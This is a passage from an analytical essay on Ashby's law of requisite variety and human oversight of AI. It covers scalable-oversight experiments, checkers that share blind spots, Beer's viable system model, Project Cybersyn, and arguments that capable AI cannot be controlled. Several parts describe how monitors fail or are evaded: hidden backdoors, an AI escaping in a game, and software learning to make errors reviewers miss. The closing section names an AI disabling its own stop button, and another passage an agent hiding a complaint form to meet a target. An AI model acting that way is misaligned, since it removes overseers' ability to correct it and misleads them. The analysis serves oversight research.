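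The result might have been different with experts or another assistant. Laboratory results also may not apply well to workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures of success.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, removed people altogether and had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 1 game in 11. From the results between many pairs of models, they estimated how often an overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent would succeed:

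| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% is hardly a success either. Still, Debate was promising in that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the auditors. Stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot.

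Engels and colleagues also worked out when an overseer should proceed in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a model that is stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a task favours the overseer enough that it beats an equally able opponent 10 times out of 11. By their formula, the overseer has a 50% chance of bridging a 400-point gap in one stage. Two stages of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four stages of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, adding stages lowers the chance of success, from 9% with one stage to 6% with two.

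The success rates in the table already assume the best number of stages, and the calculation for several stages assumes that failures at different stages are unrelated. The rates come from simple games in which researchers told the models to misbehave, so they aren't estimates of how often real oversight would fail. But they show that the weaker side's chances depend heavily on the task, which an organisation can sometimes choose.

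### Who checks the checker

Every tool in these examples is another complex system that can fail, so somebody has to oversee it too. If that takes another tool, that tool also needs oversight. AI can also make oversight circular. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that AI systems may help to write the monitors, tests and logs that later oversee AI. A fault, or deliberate sabotage, could then affect both the system and the tools meant to detect the problem.

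Ashby met a similar puzzle when he asked who makes a regulator. He answered that another regulator does, and he traced the first ones back to natural selection. He added that a regulator can build another with greater capacity than its own. This removes the logical objection to the chain, but being able to build a powerful checker doesn't show that it works.

A better reply is that checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes dozens of divisions, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. The chain of checkers can then end with something simple enough for people to verify directly. A checker may also be weaker than the system it checks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites several examples of small specialised checkers that improved a stronger model's work.

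Researchers have also tried to make harder questions checkable. In a debate between two AI systems, each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so a weaker judge may learn things it couldn't have discovered alone. But a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument so complicated that the opponent can't find it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to mathematical work on when debate stays reliable despite such arguments.

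Many decisions have no easy check. To tell whether a customer deserves a refund, the shop's checker has to weigh the same receipt and explanation as the refund software, so checking the decision is about as hard as making it. Confirming an error that somebody has pointed out is also easier than establishing that there are none. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only an agent's outputs will miss some of its errors.

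The shop can avoid an endless chain of checkers by measuring how well one performs. It could mix 100 claims with known errors into the checker's work and count how many it flags. If it flags 80, it probably catches between 71% and 87% of errors of that kind. But the test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and the shop has to repeat it after every update.

### When checkers share blind spots

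The shop's filter misses 1.2 of the six errors an hour. Suppose the shop adds another checker that, like the filter, flags 60 decisions an hour and finds 80% of all errors. The benefit depends on whether it finds the errors that the filter misses:

| Share of the filter's missed errors that the new checker catches | Errors unseen each hour | Errors unseen in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (its errors are independent of the filter's) | 0.24 | About 10 |
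| 40% | 0.72 | About 29 |
| None (it misses the same errors) | 1.2 | 48 |

The independent checker also gives the reviewer more work. If its false alarms are independent too, the reviewer has about 111 different decisions to check each hour. Checking them takes 55 minutes and leaves almost no time for random checks.

The shop can't tell which row of the table it is in by comparing the two checkers' results. Statisticians can estimate total errors from two independent searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of errors found in both. In a week with 240 errors, each checker finds 192. If the checkers are independent, about 154 of these are the same, and the formula gives about 240. If they share a blind spot, they find the same 192 errors, and the formula gives 192. The shop would conclude that it had caught everything, when it had missed 48. *Beyond accuracy* (2026),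 a paper on AI in public services, makes the same point about its own experiment, in which all versions of the AI system came from one model family, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Shared errors may be common among AI models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models make the same mistakes than they would by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91% instead, the extra 9 points are half of the 18 between chance and complete agreement, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The measure used by Goel and colleagues refines this calculation by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for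 each model's confidence.

They compared 130 models in groups of similar accuracy, pairing only models from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this continues, the shop will find it harder to buy a checker, even from another company, that catches what its refund software misses.

AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges favored similar models, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for differences in accuracy.

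The results from Goel and colleagues have limits. The similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions, which are unlike most work that people want to oversee, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The study also didn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

Human reviewers may differ from one another in their errors more than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 20.9% of specific criticisms overlapped between AI reviewers, about six times the rate between human reviewers. The overlap between a human and an AI reviewer was also low, at 5.1%, and 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on most of the passages that a human panel did, but made only about half of the same specific criticisms. These results favour adding an AI reviewer to a human panel over replacing the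 panel with AI reviewers.

People and models also have different strengths in detecting deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were good at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

A checker can also differ from the main system by using different evidence. If both of the shop's checkers read the same scanned receipt, bad handwriting may cause both to fail. A checker that looked at the shop's delivery records wouldn't have that problem, even if it were less accurate overall.

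### When more capacity is needed, and when it doesn't help

An organisation has to strengthen its overseers when the variety they face is part of the system's purpose and nobody can remove it. A hospital, for example, can't refuse patients with unusual illnesses just because they are harder to treat. Where an organisation can remove variety without losing much, doing so is usually better than adding checkers, because each new checker has its own faults and needs oversight too.

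More capacity doesn't help an overseer who has no time to act. Hiring reviewers increases the number of claims the shop can check, but each check still takes 30 seconds. If the software sends payments within one second, even 100 reviewers will be too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for assessing agents while they operate, since some of their mistakes are costly or irreversible. The shop must therefore either hold payments until a reviewer has looked at them or let a tool block payments by itself.

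Overseers also need the authority to act on what they find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists effective interventions as a condition for oversight, alongside detectable errors and a capable overseer. Formal authority may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that where the employer measures throughput, overriding the system must not harm an overseer's career.

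Suppose a better filter lets the refund reviewer find all six errors each hour, but each reversal takes five minutes of paperwork. Correcting them then takes half of every hour. If the shop judges reviewers by the number of claims they close, a reviewer who reverses nothing will look twice as productive as one who corrects every error.

The same book describes a worse case, in which a ration shop in India denied someone food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. No identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal. A more accurate warning that the system was wrong would have helped only if it reached somebody who could hand over the food.

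## Dividing oversight among levels of an organisation

The head of a national ration system can't look into every refusal at every shop, but can still govern the system if people nearer the shops settle most disputes and pass on only the few they can't settle. The people at the top then need enough variety to handle those few, and the lower levels have to supply the rest of the variety.

Suppose the refund shop grows into a chain of ten branches, each with its own software, its own reviewer and 600 claims an hour. Branch staff refer 20 of the 6,000 hourly claims to head office, where managers settle 19 and take one to the directors. The directors might make a single rule, such as refunding anything that arrives broken. Managers turn it into budgets and limits for the ten branches, and the software applies these to thousands of claims. A handful of directors can govern a chain with far more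 claims than they could read because each level filters what it passes up (attenuation) and expands what it passes down (amplification). Amplification also multiplies the directors' mistakes, since the software applies a badly worded rule to just as many claims.

The arrangement works only if the branches decide the other 5,980 claims well. If they decide them badly and don't report it, the arrangement hides their errors from the directors.

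### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to whole organisations. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) traces the development of a plan he first published in 1972. The plan lists five functions that any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment.

*Operations* (System 1) do the organisation's work, and here they are the ten branches. Each branch deals with its own disturbances and sends up only a few figures. Beer proposed comparing what a unit produces with what it could produce now and with what it could produce after investment. If a factory makes 48 tonnes a day, could make 60 now and could make 80 after investment, its productivity is 48/60, or 0.8, and its overall performance is 48/80, or 0.6. These ratios leave out nearly all the detail, but they let a manager compare a cement works with a textile mill. Beer also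 held that each unit is itself a viable system, with its own version of all five functions. He called this *recursion*.

*Coordination* (System 2) stops the units from disturbing one another. A shared list of settled claims, for example, prevents a customer from collecting the same refund at two branches. Without shared lists and schedules, a manager might have to settle disputes between any two of the ten branches.

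*Day-to-day management* (System 3) divides money and staff among the branches and holds them to agreed results. Its managers read summaries and respond with budgets and rules. Because the summaries come from the people being judged, Beer gave the managers a separate audit channel, System 3*, to look at the work directly. Suppose a branch reports that 1% of its decisions are wrong, and an auditor who checks 300 finds nine errors instead of the expected three. If the branch's figure were right, fewer than one in 200 such audits would find nine or more errors.

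Staff in *Outlook* (System 4) monitor the outside world and look ahead. They face far more variety than they can follow, so they pick out a few developments that matter, such as a new kind of fraud or a change in consumer law, and turn these into plans and trials for the branches.

*Policy* (System 5) belongs to the directors. They decide what the chain is for and settle disagreements between managers who want to keep the current software running and planners who want to replace it. In Ashby's terms they are the controller, so they need to know little about individual claims.

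Summaries can leave out urgent news along with trivial news. Beer therefore added an alarm channel, which he called *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. When a branch's results fall outside their expected range, an alert goes first to the branch. If staff there haven't corrected the problem within a set time, the alert goes to head office, and later to the directors. An unexpectedly good result can trigger an alert too, since other branches may want to copy it.

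The time limit protects the branch's freedom to solve its own problems, but it also causes delay. If each of two levels has an hour to respond, the directors hear of a fault only after two hours, which is longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital made its losses. The most dangerous faults therefore need alerts that skip the intermediate levels. These alerts must be few, or they will overwhelm the directors as the alarms at Three Mile Island overwhelmed the operators.

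Much of the evidence that Beer's model works comes from Beer himself, who reported efficiency gains of 30 to 60% over four decades of consulting, according to *The VSM Guide* (Walker, 2020). These figures can't show how much the companies would have improved without the model. Walker had hoped to ask small businesses what the model had done for them, but found that most of its users were extremely large companies.

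### Project Cybersyn

The best-known attempt to use the model was in Chile. Beer arrived there in November 1971, a year after the socialist president Salvador Allende took office, and helped design a system for managing the industries the government was nationalising. The magazine Cabinet (2012) describes a plan to run the economy in close to real time with one mainframe computer and a network of telex machines, which exchange typed messages over long distances.

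*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) explains that the project team modelled the factories to help choose which figures each should send, such as output, stocks of raw materials, energy use and the number of absent workers. Software in Santiago, called Cyberstride, compared each new figure with earlier ones to classify a change as a passing fluctuation, a sudden jump or the start of a trend. Under the design, only a significant change would produce an alert, which would go first to the factory's managers and reach higher officials only if the problem lasted too long. The team also built an operations room where officials would see the filtered results on wall displays.

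In October 1972, truck owners who opposed the government went on strike, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were running short and which trucks and roads they could still use. Gustavo Silva, an energy official, later said the network helped them use about 200 trucks to supply the capital while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

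The telex machines were a success during the strike, but the strike was a poor test of Beer's model. People wrote and read the messages themselves, so there was little evidence of whether the software could pick out the right problems, and the operations room wasn't ready. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, so it is hard to tell how much the network contributed to the outcome.

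According to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the system was never completely implemented. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could compare factories that used the system with similar ones that didn't, so writers have had to judge it mostly by its aims. Medina includes decentralised management among them, but KoozArch's *How to manage a national economy* reports that Fernando Flores, the official who invited Beer, saw management cybernetics as a way to increase control over the nationalised sector as well as to raise production.

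Later assessments disagree just as widely. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* presents the project as a way for powerful men to make decisions about production and labour. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls it a "masterful branding effort". A more sympathetic history, *The science of the unknowable*, treats all of Beer's work as an attempt to live with a world that can always surprise us. On that reading, local freedom to respond would be essential.

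The design can support either political reading. A factory had some autonomy if it had time to fix its own problems before anyone else heard of them. But whoever chose the figures, the expected ranges and the time limits could reduce that autonomy to almost nothing without changing the machines.

### Scale as well as variety

The strike disrupted transport across the country simultaneously. Together, factory managers had many possible responses, but no manager could reroute the nation's trucks alone. Counting responses doesn't reveal this kind of weakness. In *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, Bar-Yam (2004) extended Ashby's law to cover such cases by asking how many parts of a system must act together.

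Suppose that in any hour the software at each of the chain's ten branches has an even chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and that each branch's reviewer can either leave it running or switch it off. The faults and the responses each have a variety of 10 bits. The reviewers can deal with every combination of faults even if each watches only their own branch.

Now suppose a bad update reaches all ten branches. It takes one of two equally likely forms: one requires every branch to go back to the old software, and the other requires every branch to install a patch. The branches share customer records, and mixing the two remedies would corrupt them. No reviewer can tell from one branch's claims which form it is. The disturbance has a variety of 1 bit and the reviewers' responses have 10 bits, but if each reviewer guesses, the chance that all ten choose the right remedy is 1 in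 1,024. Somebody has to compare the branches and give them all the same instruction.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, turned this idea into a theorem. They pair each part of a system, here a reviewer, with the situation that part has to answer. If xᵢ is a reviewer's response and yᵢ is the situation at that branch, the reviewer matches the situation when

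H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0,

which means that anyone who knew the response could work out the situation. This requires a different response to each situation, so situations that don't need different responses count as one. The team matches its environment if every reviewer does.

To measure variety at different scales, an analyst splits the team into two groups, then keeps splitting one group at a time until each reviewer is alone. Variety at scale 1, written C(1), is the entropy of the whole team's behaviour. Each split adds a value, starting with C(2), equal to the mutual information between the two groups it separates. This value is zero if the groups act independently and reaches its maximum if one group's actions completely reveal the other's.

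The theorem states that a team that matches its environment must have at least as much variety as the environment at every scale:

C_team(n) ≥ C_environment(n) for every n.

The proof rests on the fact that each response reveals its situation. If the situations in two groups of branches are related, the two groups' responses must be related at least as strongly. The result holds however the analyst splits the team, provided that the environment is split in the same way. For the ten reviewers, the values in bits are:

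| | Scale 1 | Each scale from 2 to 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate faults | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One fault everywhere | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Reviewers who act independently | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewers who all follow one instruction | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Independent reviewers have enough variety to match the separate faults, but too little to match the common fault at any scale above the first. Reviewers who only follow a shared instruction can match the common fault but not the separate faults, which require 10 bits of variety at scale 1 when these reviewers have only 1.

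The sums are equal because the values always add up to the total variety of the parts counted separately, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also proved. A team that gains coordination therefore loses independence unless its members gain new responses. If each reviewer has one switch for local faults and another for instructions from head office, the team can deal with both kinds of fault. The sum rises to 20 bits, with 11 at scale 1 and 1 at each of the other nine scales.

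Like Ashby's law, the theorem can show that a team will fail but not that it will succeed. It also doesn't require a central commander. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of two thermostats that each respond to their own room. If the rooms always get cold together, the heaters come on together, although nothing connects them. The ten reviewers need head office only because none of them can identify the common fault alone.

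An organisation may need a coordinated response to some matters and separate local responses to others. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that a single national education policy can't suit districts with different needs, but that it would be ineffective for each city to set its own rules for international trade. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, compare the two kinds of response with a body's muscles, whose fibres have to pull together to move a limb, and its immune system, whose cells respond separately to threats in their own surroundings. They argue that hierarchy suits large coordinated actions because it filters out detail, and fails at fine-grained tasks for the same reason.

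Local regulation seems to work well for traffic lights. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) reports that lights that adjusted themselves to nearby traffic came close to the theoretical best performance at every density of cars. The comparison was with lights that didn't adapt at all, so the result is stronger evidence for responding to traffic than for doing so without central control.

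### Fleets of AI agents

Companies that run many AI agents also have to divide oversight among levels. *The CASE Framework*, a 2026 preprint, borrows several of Beer's ideas and assigns a different discipline to each of four layers: control theory for a single agent, complex systems theory for groups of agents, cybernetics for people who supervise agents, and operations engineering for the whole fleet.

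In the supervisory layer, automated systems deal with routine problems, AI investigates unusual ones, and people make the remaining decisions. Each department supervises its own agents within limits set by the company, an arrangement Beer called recursion. The most severe alerts go directly to an accountable executive. The company also has to monitor its own oversight, for instance by timing how quickly staff can override an agent in drills.

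The framework's main warning is that organisations can easily deploy more agents than they can oversee. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 agents form 4,950. These figures are upper limits, since most pairs may never affect each other. The same paper includes a more useful measure, k, which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total if k stays at 0.5, and ten if it stays at 0.9. If k is 1 or more, failures can spread through the fleet. The proposed remedies include dividing agents into isolated groups to limit how far a failure can spread. Isolation doesn't protect against a fault in a model that every group uses, so the framework also recommends using different models for critical work.

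In an invented scenario from the paper, an agent mistakes a harmless login for one made with a stolen password and records its conclusion in a shared store. Other agents read the record, lock accounts and disconnect devices, and human reviewers receive thousands of plausible tickets. Adding a reviewer for every hundred tickets would help little, because all the tickets have the same cause. Somebody has to recognise that cause and be able to stop every agent from using the record.

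The mathematics is weaker than the practical advice. Besides the inequality discussed earlier, the paper requires that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the overseer's. But the right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer meets this condition, including one who does nothing, so it can't distinguish good oversight from bad.

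The testing consisted of three studies of public documents. In the first, AI models sorted 62 incidents by the layers involved, and the lead author settled disagreements. The paper reports that 82% of the incidents involved more than one layer. This figure depends on judgements about secondary causes, and two models from different companies agreed poorly on those. Their lists overlapped by an average of 0.173, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The second study found that none of 22 software tools fully covered interactions between agents.

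The third study placed all 35 company deployments it examined in the lowest band of maturity. It counted any safeguard that a company hadn't described publicly as absent, so the deployments may be more mature than their scores suggest. Two of the paper's predictions failed. One was that human supervision would be the weakest layer, but interactions between agents scored lowest. The researchers report that they have run large agent systems, but they did not test the framework in a controlled trial or simulation. The studies may show where safeguards are missing, but they do not show whether companies that adopt CASE have fewer failures.

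### When levels work against each other

A lower level can appear to absorb disturbances when it is only failing to report them. Chin and colleagues list distortion and bias among the ways a controller's information can fail. If directors reward branches for low error counts, staff have a reason to record fewer errors. If reports of serious problems must pass through three levels, and each level passes on 80% of those it receives, the directors will hear of only about half the problems.

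Alarms can avoid this only if they use data that the people below can't adjust. Cybersyn's alerts relied on figures from the factories, so a manager who wanted to avoid attention could have kept those figures within the expected range. An audit is harder to evade if the auditors choose which cases to examine and don't work for the manager whose branch they are checking.

Local fixes can also conflict. Suppose the chain's fraud team makes the software refuse any claim without a photograph. The complaints team, which has to keep customers satisfied, then starts sending a £20 credit to anyone the software refuses. The fraud team reports fewer false refunds and the complaints team reports happier customers, while people who invent claims collect £20 each time. Both teams have met their targets, so neither has a reason to raise an alarm. They lack what Chin and colleagues call horizontal alignment,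 which means that the goals of subsystems must fit together wherever their work overlaps. In Beer's model, coordination should catch the conflict, but it can only do so if somebody compares the two teams' results.

The people or machines at a lower level may also pursue different goals from those above them, which is a failure of vertical alignment. For example, workers at Chile's Yarur mill, the largest textile factory in Latin America, went on strike in 1971, before Beer arrived. According to Jacobin, the strike, rather than any move by the government's opponents, soon forced Allende's administration to change course. A planner in Santiago might have classed the strike as a disturbance, but the workers were setting their own goals.

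Software can depart from its owners' goals without wanting anything. If the chain tells an AI agent to reduce complaints, the agent might do so by making the complaint form harder to find. Head office would see complaints fall and might give the agent more freedom.

Directors can't remove this risk by taking discretion away from branches, because branches need it to deal with disturbances. If directors required head office to approve every refund, all 6,000 claims an hour would go back to head office.

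## Objections to the law and to its use against human oversight

One objection to Ashby's law as a whole is that it may only be an elaborate way to state the obvious. Anyone can see without a theorem that head office couldn't handle 6,000 refund claims an hour.

### A tautology with uses

Dewhurst called the law a "limited tautology" and argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it. Dewhurst also warned that they may overlook options when they design controllers, but accepted the idea as one strategy among others for certain control problems.

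Ashby had already conceded that the law is a theorem about tables, and that its simple forms are obvious and "hardly deserving statement". For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures and distances must have a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law became useful when the numbers were too large for intuition. Other trivial reasoning can also lead to results that few people would guess. Nobody has as many as a million hairs on their head, so in any city of more than a million people, at least two have exactly the same number.

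The law is a theorem, so a phenomenon that seems to contradict it must lie outside its assumptions. Principia Cybernetica Web describes a bacterium that finds food with only two actions. This is consistent with the law, because the theorem allows for buffering and for tolerable variation in outcomes.

If the law's defenders explain every success of a simple regulator by appealing to buffering after the fact, no observation could contradict the law. It makes a prediction about a real system only if the buffering is measured independently, for instance by holding the regulator fixed and recording how much the outcomes vary. Dewhurst's warning about missed options is also sound, because an engineer who believes that a water bath needs as many heater settings as there are disturbances may buy a better heater when a lid would be enough.

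### The dictator's one man-power

Ashby's boldest example of a large case was his claim that Hitler, as a regulator, had the power of only one man.

A dictator who worked 16 hours a day at 10 bits a second, the rate that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, could make roughly 576,000 yes-or-no decisions a day. In a country of 80 million people, that allows one decision about each person every 139 days, so a dictator who tried to govern case by case would leave almost everything undecided.

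In practice, dictators set targets, and officials and police respond to particular people and events. The dictator is then mostly a controller in Ashby's sense, and the capacity to regulate belongs to the whole regime. A dictator's personal capacity to regulate also doesn't limit the size of the effects he can cause. An order to invade a neighbouring country takes very few bits and can kill millions of people. Ashby's claim is therefore plausible for what Hitler could regulate personally, but misleading as a measure of what he could bring about.

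Someone who oversees an AI system may likewise direct it with a few instructions, provided that it carries them out as intended.

Ashby's claim is also less exact than he thought, because nobody can test it without first deciding which outcomes Hitler was trying to regulate.

### Measuring the variety of software

Claims about software face this difficulty too. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, asks how many states a heating system has if its thermostat has a scale from 0 to 100°C. A Fahrenheit scale would have more marks, but the thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so for control purposes the system has two states, too cold or warm enough. Berrisford also imagines two people who find different amounts of variety in the same lake because one regulates its water level and the other its balance of species.

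The variety of the refund software likewise depends on what somebody wants to tell apart. The memory size below is invented:

| What the observer distinguishes | Variety |
|---|---|
| Every possible content of 1 gigabyte of memory | 8 billion bits |
| Every pattern of right and wrong decisions in an hour | 600 bits |
| The same patterns, if 1 decision in 100 is wrong at random | About 48 bits |
| Whether the hour's errors exceed the five that the shop tolerates | At most 1 bit |

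Whether the reviewer can keep errors down to five an hour depends on finding the wrong decisions. The figures in the first and last rows are both correct, but neither shows whether the reviewer can do this. A critic therefore can't conclude that oversight is hopeless by comparing the first row with the reviewer's 120 bits an hour, nor can a manager conclude from the last row alone that it is easy.

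Someone who claims that a system has too much variety for its overseers therefore has to say which outcomes are acceptable, what threatens those outcomes and how long the overseers have to respond. Otherwise, no observation could show the claim to be false. If the claim is that a lone reviewer can't keep errors to five an hour, for example, the shop could test it by planting known errors and counting how many get through.

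Variety depends on the observer. This is a serious objection to loose claims about variety but a weak one to the law itself, because two people who agree on what they want from the lake can also agree on a count of the variety.

Berrisford thinks many applications of Ashby's law to institutions and nations are "more art than science", because a large business may have thousands of types of variable and nobody can calculate its variety. Berrisford adds that having enough variety doesn't help a regulator that is loosely connected to its target or has rivals acting on the same variables. Parents and teachers, for example, may push a child in different directions. An analyst can fit rivals into Ashby's table by counting their actions as disturbances, but must first identify them.

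### The impossibility argument

Some restatements of the law leave out disturbances and outcomes altogether. In *Complexity Control* (2024), it becomes a rule that whatever governs a larger complex system must be comparably complex. Gershenson describes a "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. With the law in this form, the case against human oversight takes three steps:

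1. An AI system that is more capable than people has more variety than they do.
2. To control a system, a controller needs at least as much variety as the system has.
3. People therefore cannot control an AI system that is more capable than they are.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more specifically that people can't control a superintelligent system because they can't model it. He takes Ashby to have shown that control requires such a model. He also argues that a system would have to create new knowledge to act safely amid the nearly endless possibilities of the real world, and that nobody could limit what it creates without removing the variety it needs.

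His first argument relies on the good regulator theorem for more than it can support, because a list of faults and remedies can count as a model under the theorem. His second argument is harder to dismiss and concerns the first step of the general argument.

### Does a more capable system have more variety?

A chess program may beat every human player, but it has the same legal moves in any position as a person. It wins because it chooses better, and good choices can make behaviour less varied. For example, a calculator that always gives the right answer has less variety than a pupil who makes mistakes.

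A capable system may also find actions that nobody had listed, such as a way around a permission. The first step is then true because of facts about that system and its surroundings, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "capable".

Yampolskiy's point about creative outputs is correct if people have to limit those outputs in every respect, but usually they need to limit them only in certain respects. An AI system that writes letters to customers can word them in endless ways while the payment system blocks any payment over £50. But a letter might persuade a clerk to pay £500 manually. His argument is therefore stronger for systems that can influence people than for systems that can act only through a few guarded channels.

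### Must the controller match the whole system?

The second step substitutes the total variety of the system for the variety of the disturbances. Ashby's law compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances that threaten chosen outcomes. To derive a limit on human control from his table, one must treat the AI system as the disturbance and the person as the regulator, and assume that differences in the system's behaviour lead to different outcomes that matter. This last assumption is often false. The refund software could reach the same correct decision in many different ways, and the reviewer would need no response to any of them.

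If control required matching total complexity, as the second step assumes, no AI system could control anything in the world either, because the world is more complex than any AI system in it. People would then have little reason to fear one.

Yampolskiy himself quotes a more careful result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. They showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what it could achieve without information. Control without information, such as a clamp holding an object still without measuring anything, plays much the same role in this result as buffering does in Ashby's formula.

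Automatic controllers can also have too little variety. They fail in states that nobody foresaw, and *There is no escape from Ashby's Law* adds that other people's future changes will create more such states. Replacing a human overseer with an automatic one therefore doesn't solve this problem.

### Complete control and adequate control

The conclusion that people "cannot control" a more capable system can mean that they lack full control of it, or that they can't control it well enough to meet their goals. John Flach, who studies how people work with complex technology, presents the law in *Requisite Variety* (2016) as a condition for full control. A controller that fails the condition can't bring the process into every possible state, but may still reach its goals and avoid catastrophe. For example, a householder can keep a room at 20°C despite being able to produce only a minute fraction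 of the possible arrangements of its air. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a person may lose control of the details but still control the purpose they serve.

Yampolskiy's claim is about complete control. He sets out to show that people can't have both control and safety with complete certainty. Part of his proof is a paradox in which an AI system that must follow every order receives the order "Disobey!" Whatever the system does, it fails to follow the order. This shows that no system, and no person, can follow every possible order, but it doesn't rule out people keeping outcomes within bounds.

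Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people who could control it could also control easier cases. But people who can't control the hardest case may still be able to control many others. He agrees that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he thinks that a compromise between control and autonomy could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

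He rejects such compromises because he thinks partial safety isn't enough when failure could end humanity. In Ashby's terms, he allows no unacceptable outcomes. Many people would agree with him about extinction, but that standard comes from a judgement about the stakes. The law applies to whatever bounds somebody sets, and doesn't establish that those bounds can't be met.

Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter argue that designers have a key advantage because they decide the system's goals. Stuart Russell says that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space, but that they can design their own machines differently. Yampolskiy replies that people probably won't. He estimates that about 1% of the researchers at a leading conference work on safety. He calculates that even if they were ten times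 as productive as the rest, there would be only about a 9% chance that the first general AI came from people who had designed it for safety.

That estimate is crude, since attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of how the companies that build the largest systems work. It also shifts the question from ability to effort. If it is right, people will probably fail to control such a system because they didn't try hard enough.

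### Systems that look for gaps

The calculations for the refund software assumed that its errors happen at random. A system that acts strategically could instead seek out the cases for which its overseers have no response, and averages would then understate what the overseers need. Ashby's table of five disturbances and four responses (α, β, γ and δ) illustrates this. For each of D's rows, the version below lists the responses that produce outcome a and those that produce outcome b:

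| D's row | Responses that produce a | Responses that produce b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ or δ | α |
| 2 | α or γ | None |
| 3 | β, γ or δ | None |
| 4 | γ | β or δ |
| 5 | β | γ |

As before, R sees D's row and then responds. If the target is a, R can win every time because every row has at least one response that produces it, so a hostile D does no better than a random one. If the target is b, R can win only in rows 1, 4 and 5. R beats a random D three times in five, but a hostile D always plays row 2 or 3, so R never wins.

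Entropy does not measure this difference. If D always plays row 2, the disturbance has zero entropy, so the entropy version of the law sets no minimum on R's variety. R can hold the outcome constant, but cannot make it b.

A hostile D also gains by hiding its move. Suppose the target is again a, but R must choose without seeing the row. Response γ produces a in four of the five rows, so always playing it wins 80% of the time against a random D. But a D that knows R's habit plays row 5 and wins every time. R does best against such a D by choosing β or γ with equal probability, which gives at least a 50% chance of a in every row. Random responses were a handicap for the broken thermostat, but they protect a regulator whose opponent could otherwise predict it, and auditors have the same reason to choose cases at random.

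In the refund shop, the filter misses 1.2 of the six errors an hour if its blind spot is unrelated to where the errors fall. If all six fell in the blind spot, nobody would see them. The errors would then be more alike, so their entropy would go down while the harm went up. This could happen without any intention to deceive. If the shop trained the software to minimize reversed decisions, the software could learn to make the errors that reviewers miss. In the games Engels and colleagues designed, opponents hid things deliberately, and much weaker overseers rarely spotted the hidden fault in a program.

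A strategic system might also change the outcome table. Ashby treats the table as fixed, so his regulator always keeps all its columns, which are its possible responses. An AI system that disabled its own stop button would remove a column, and an earlier count of the overseer's responses would then be too high.

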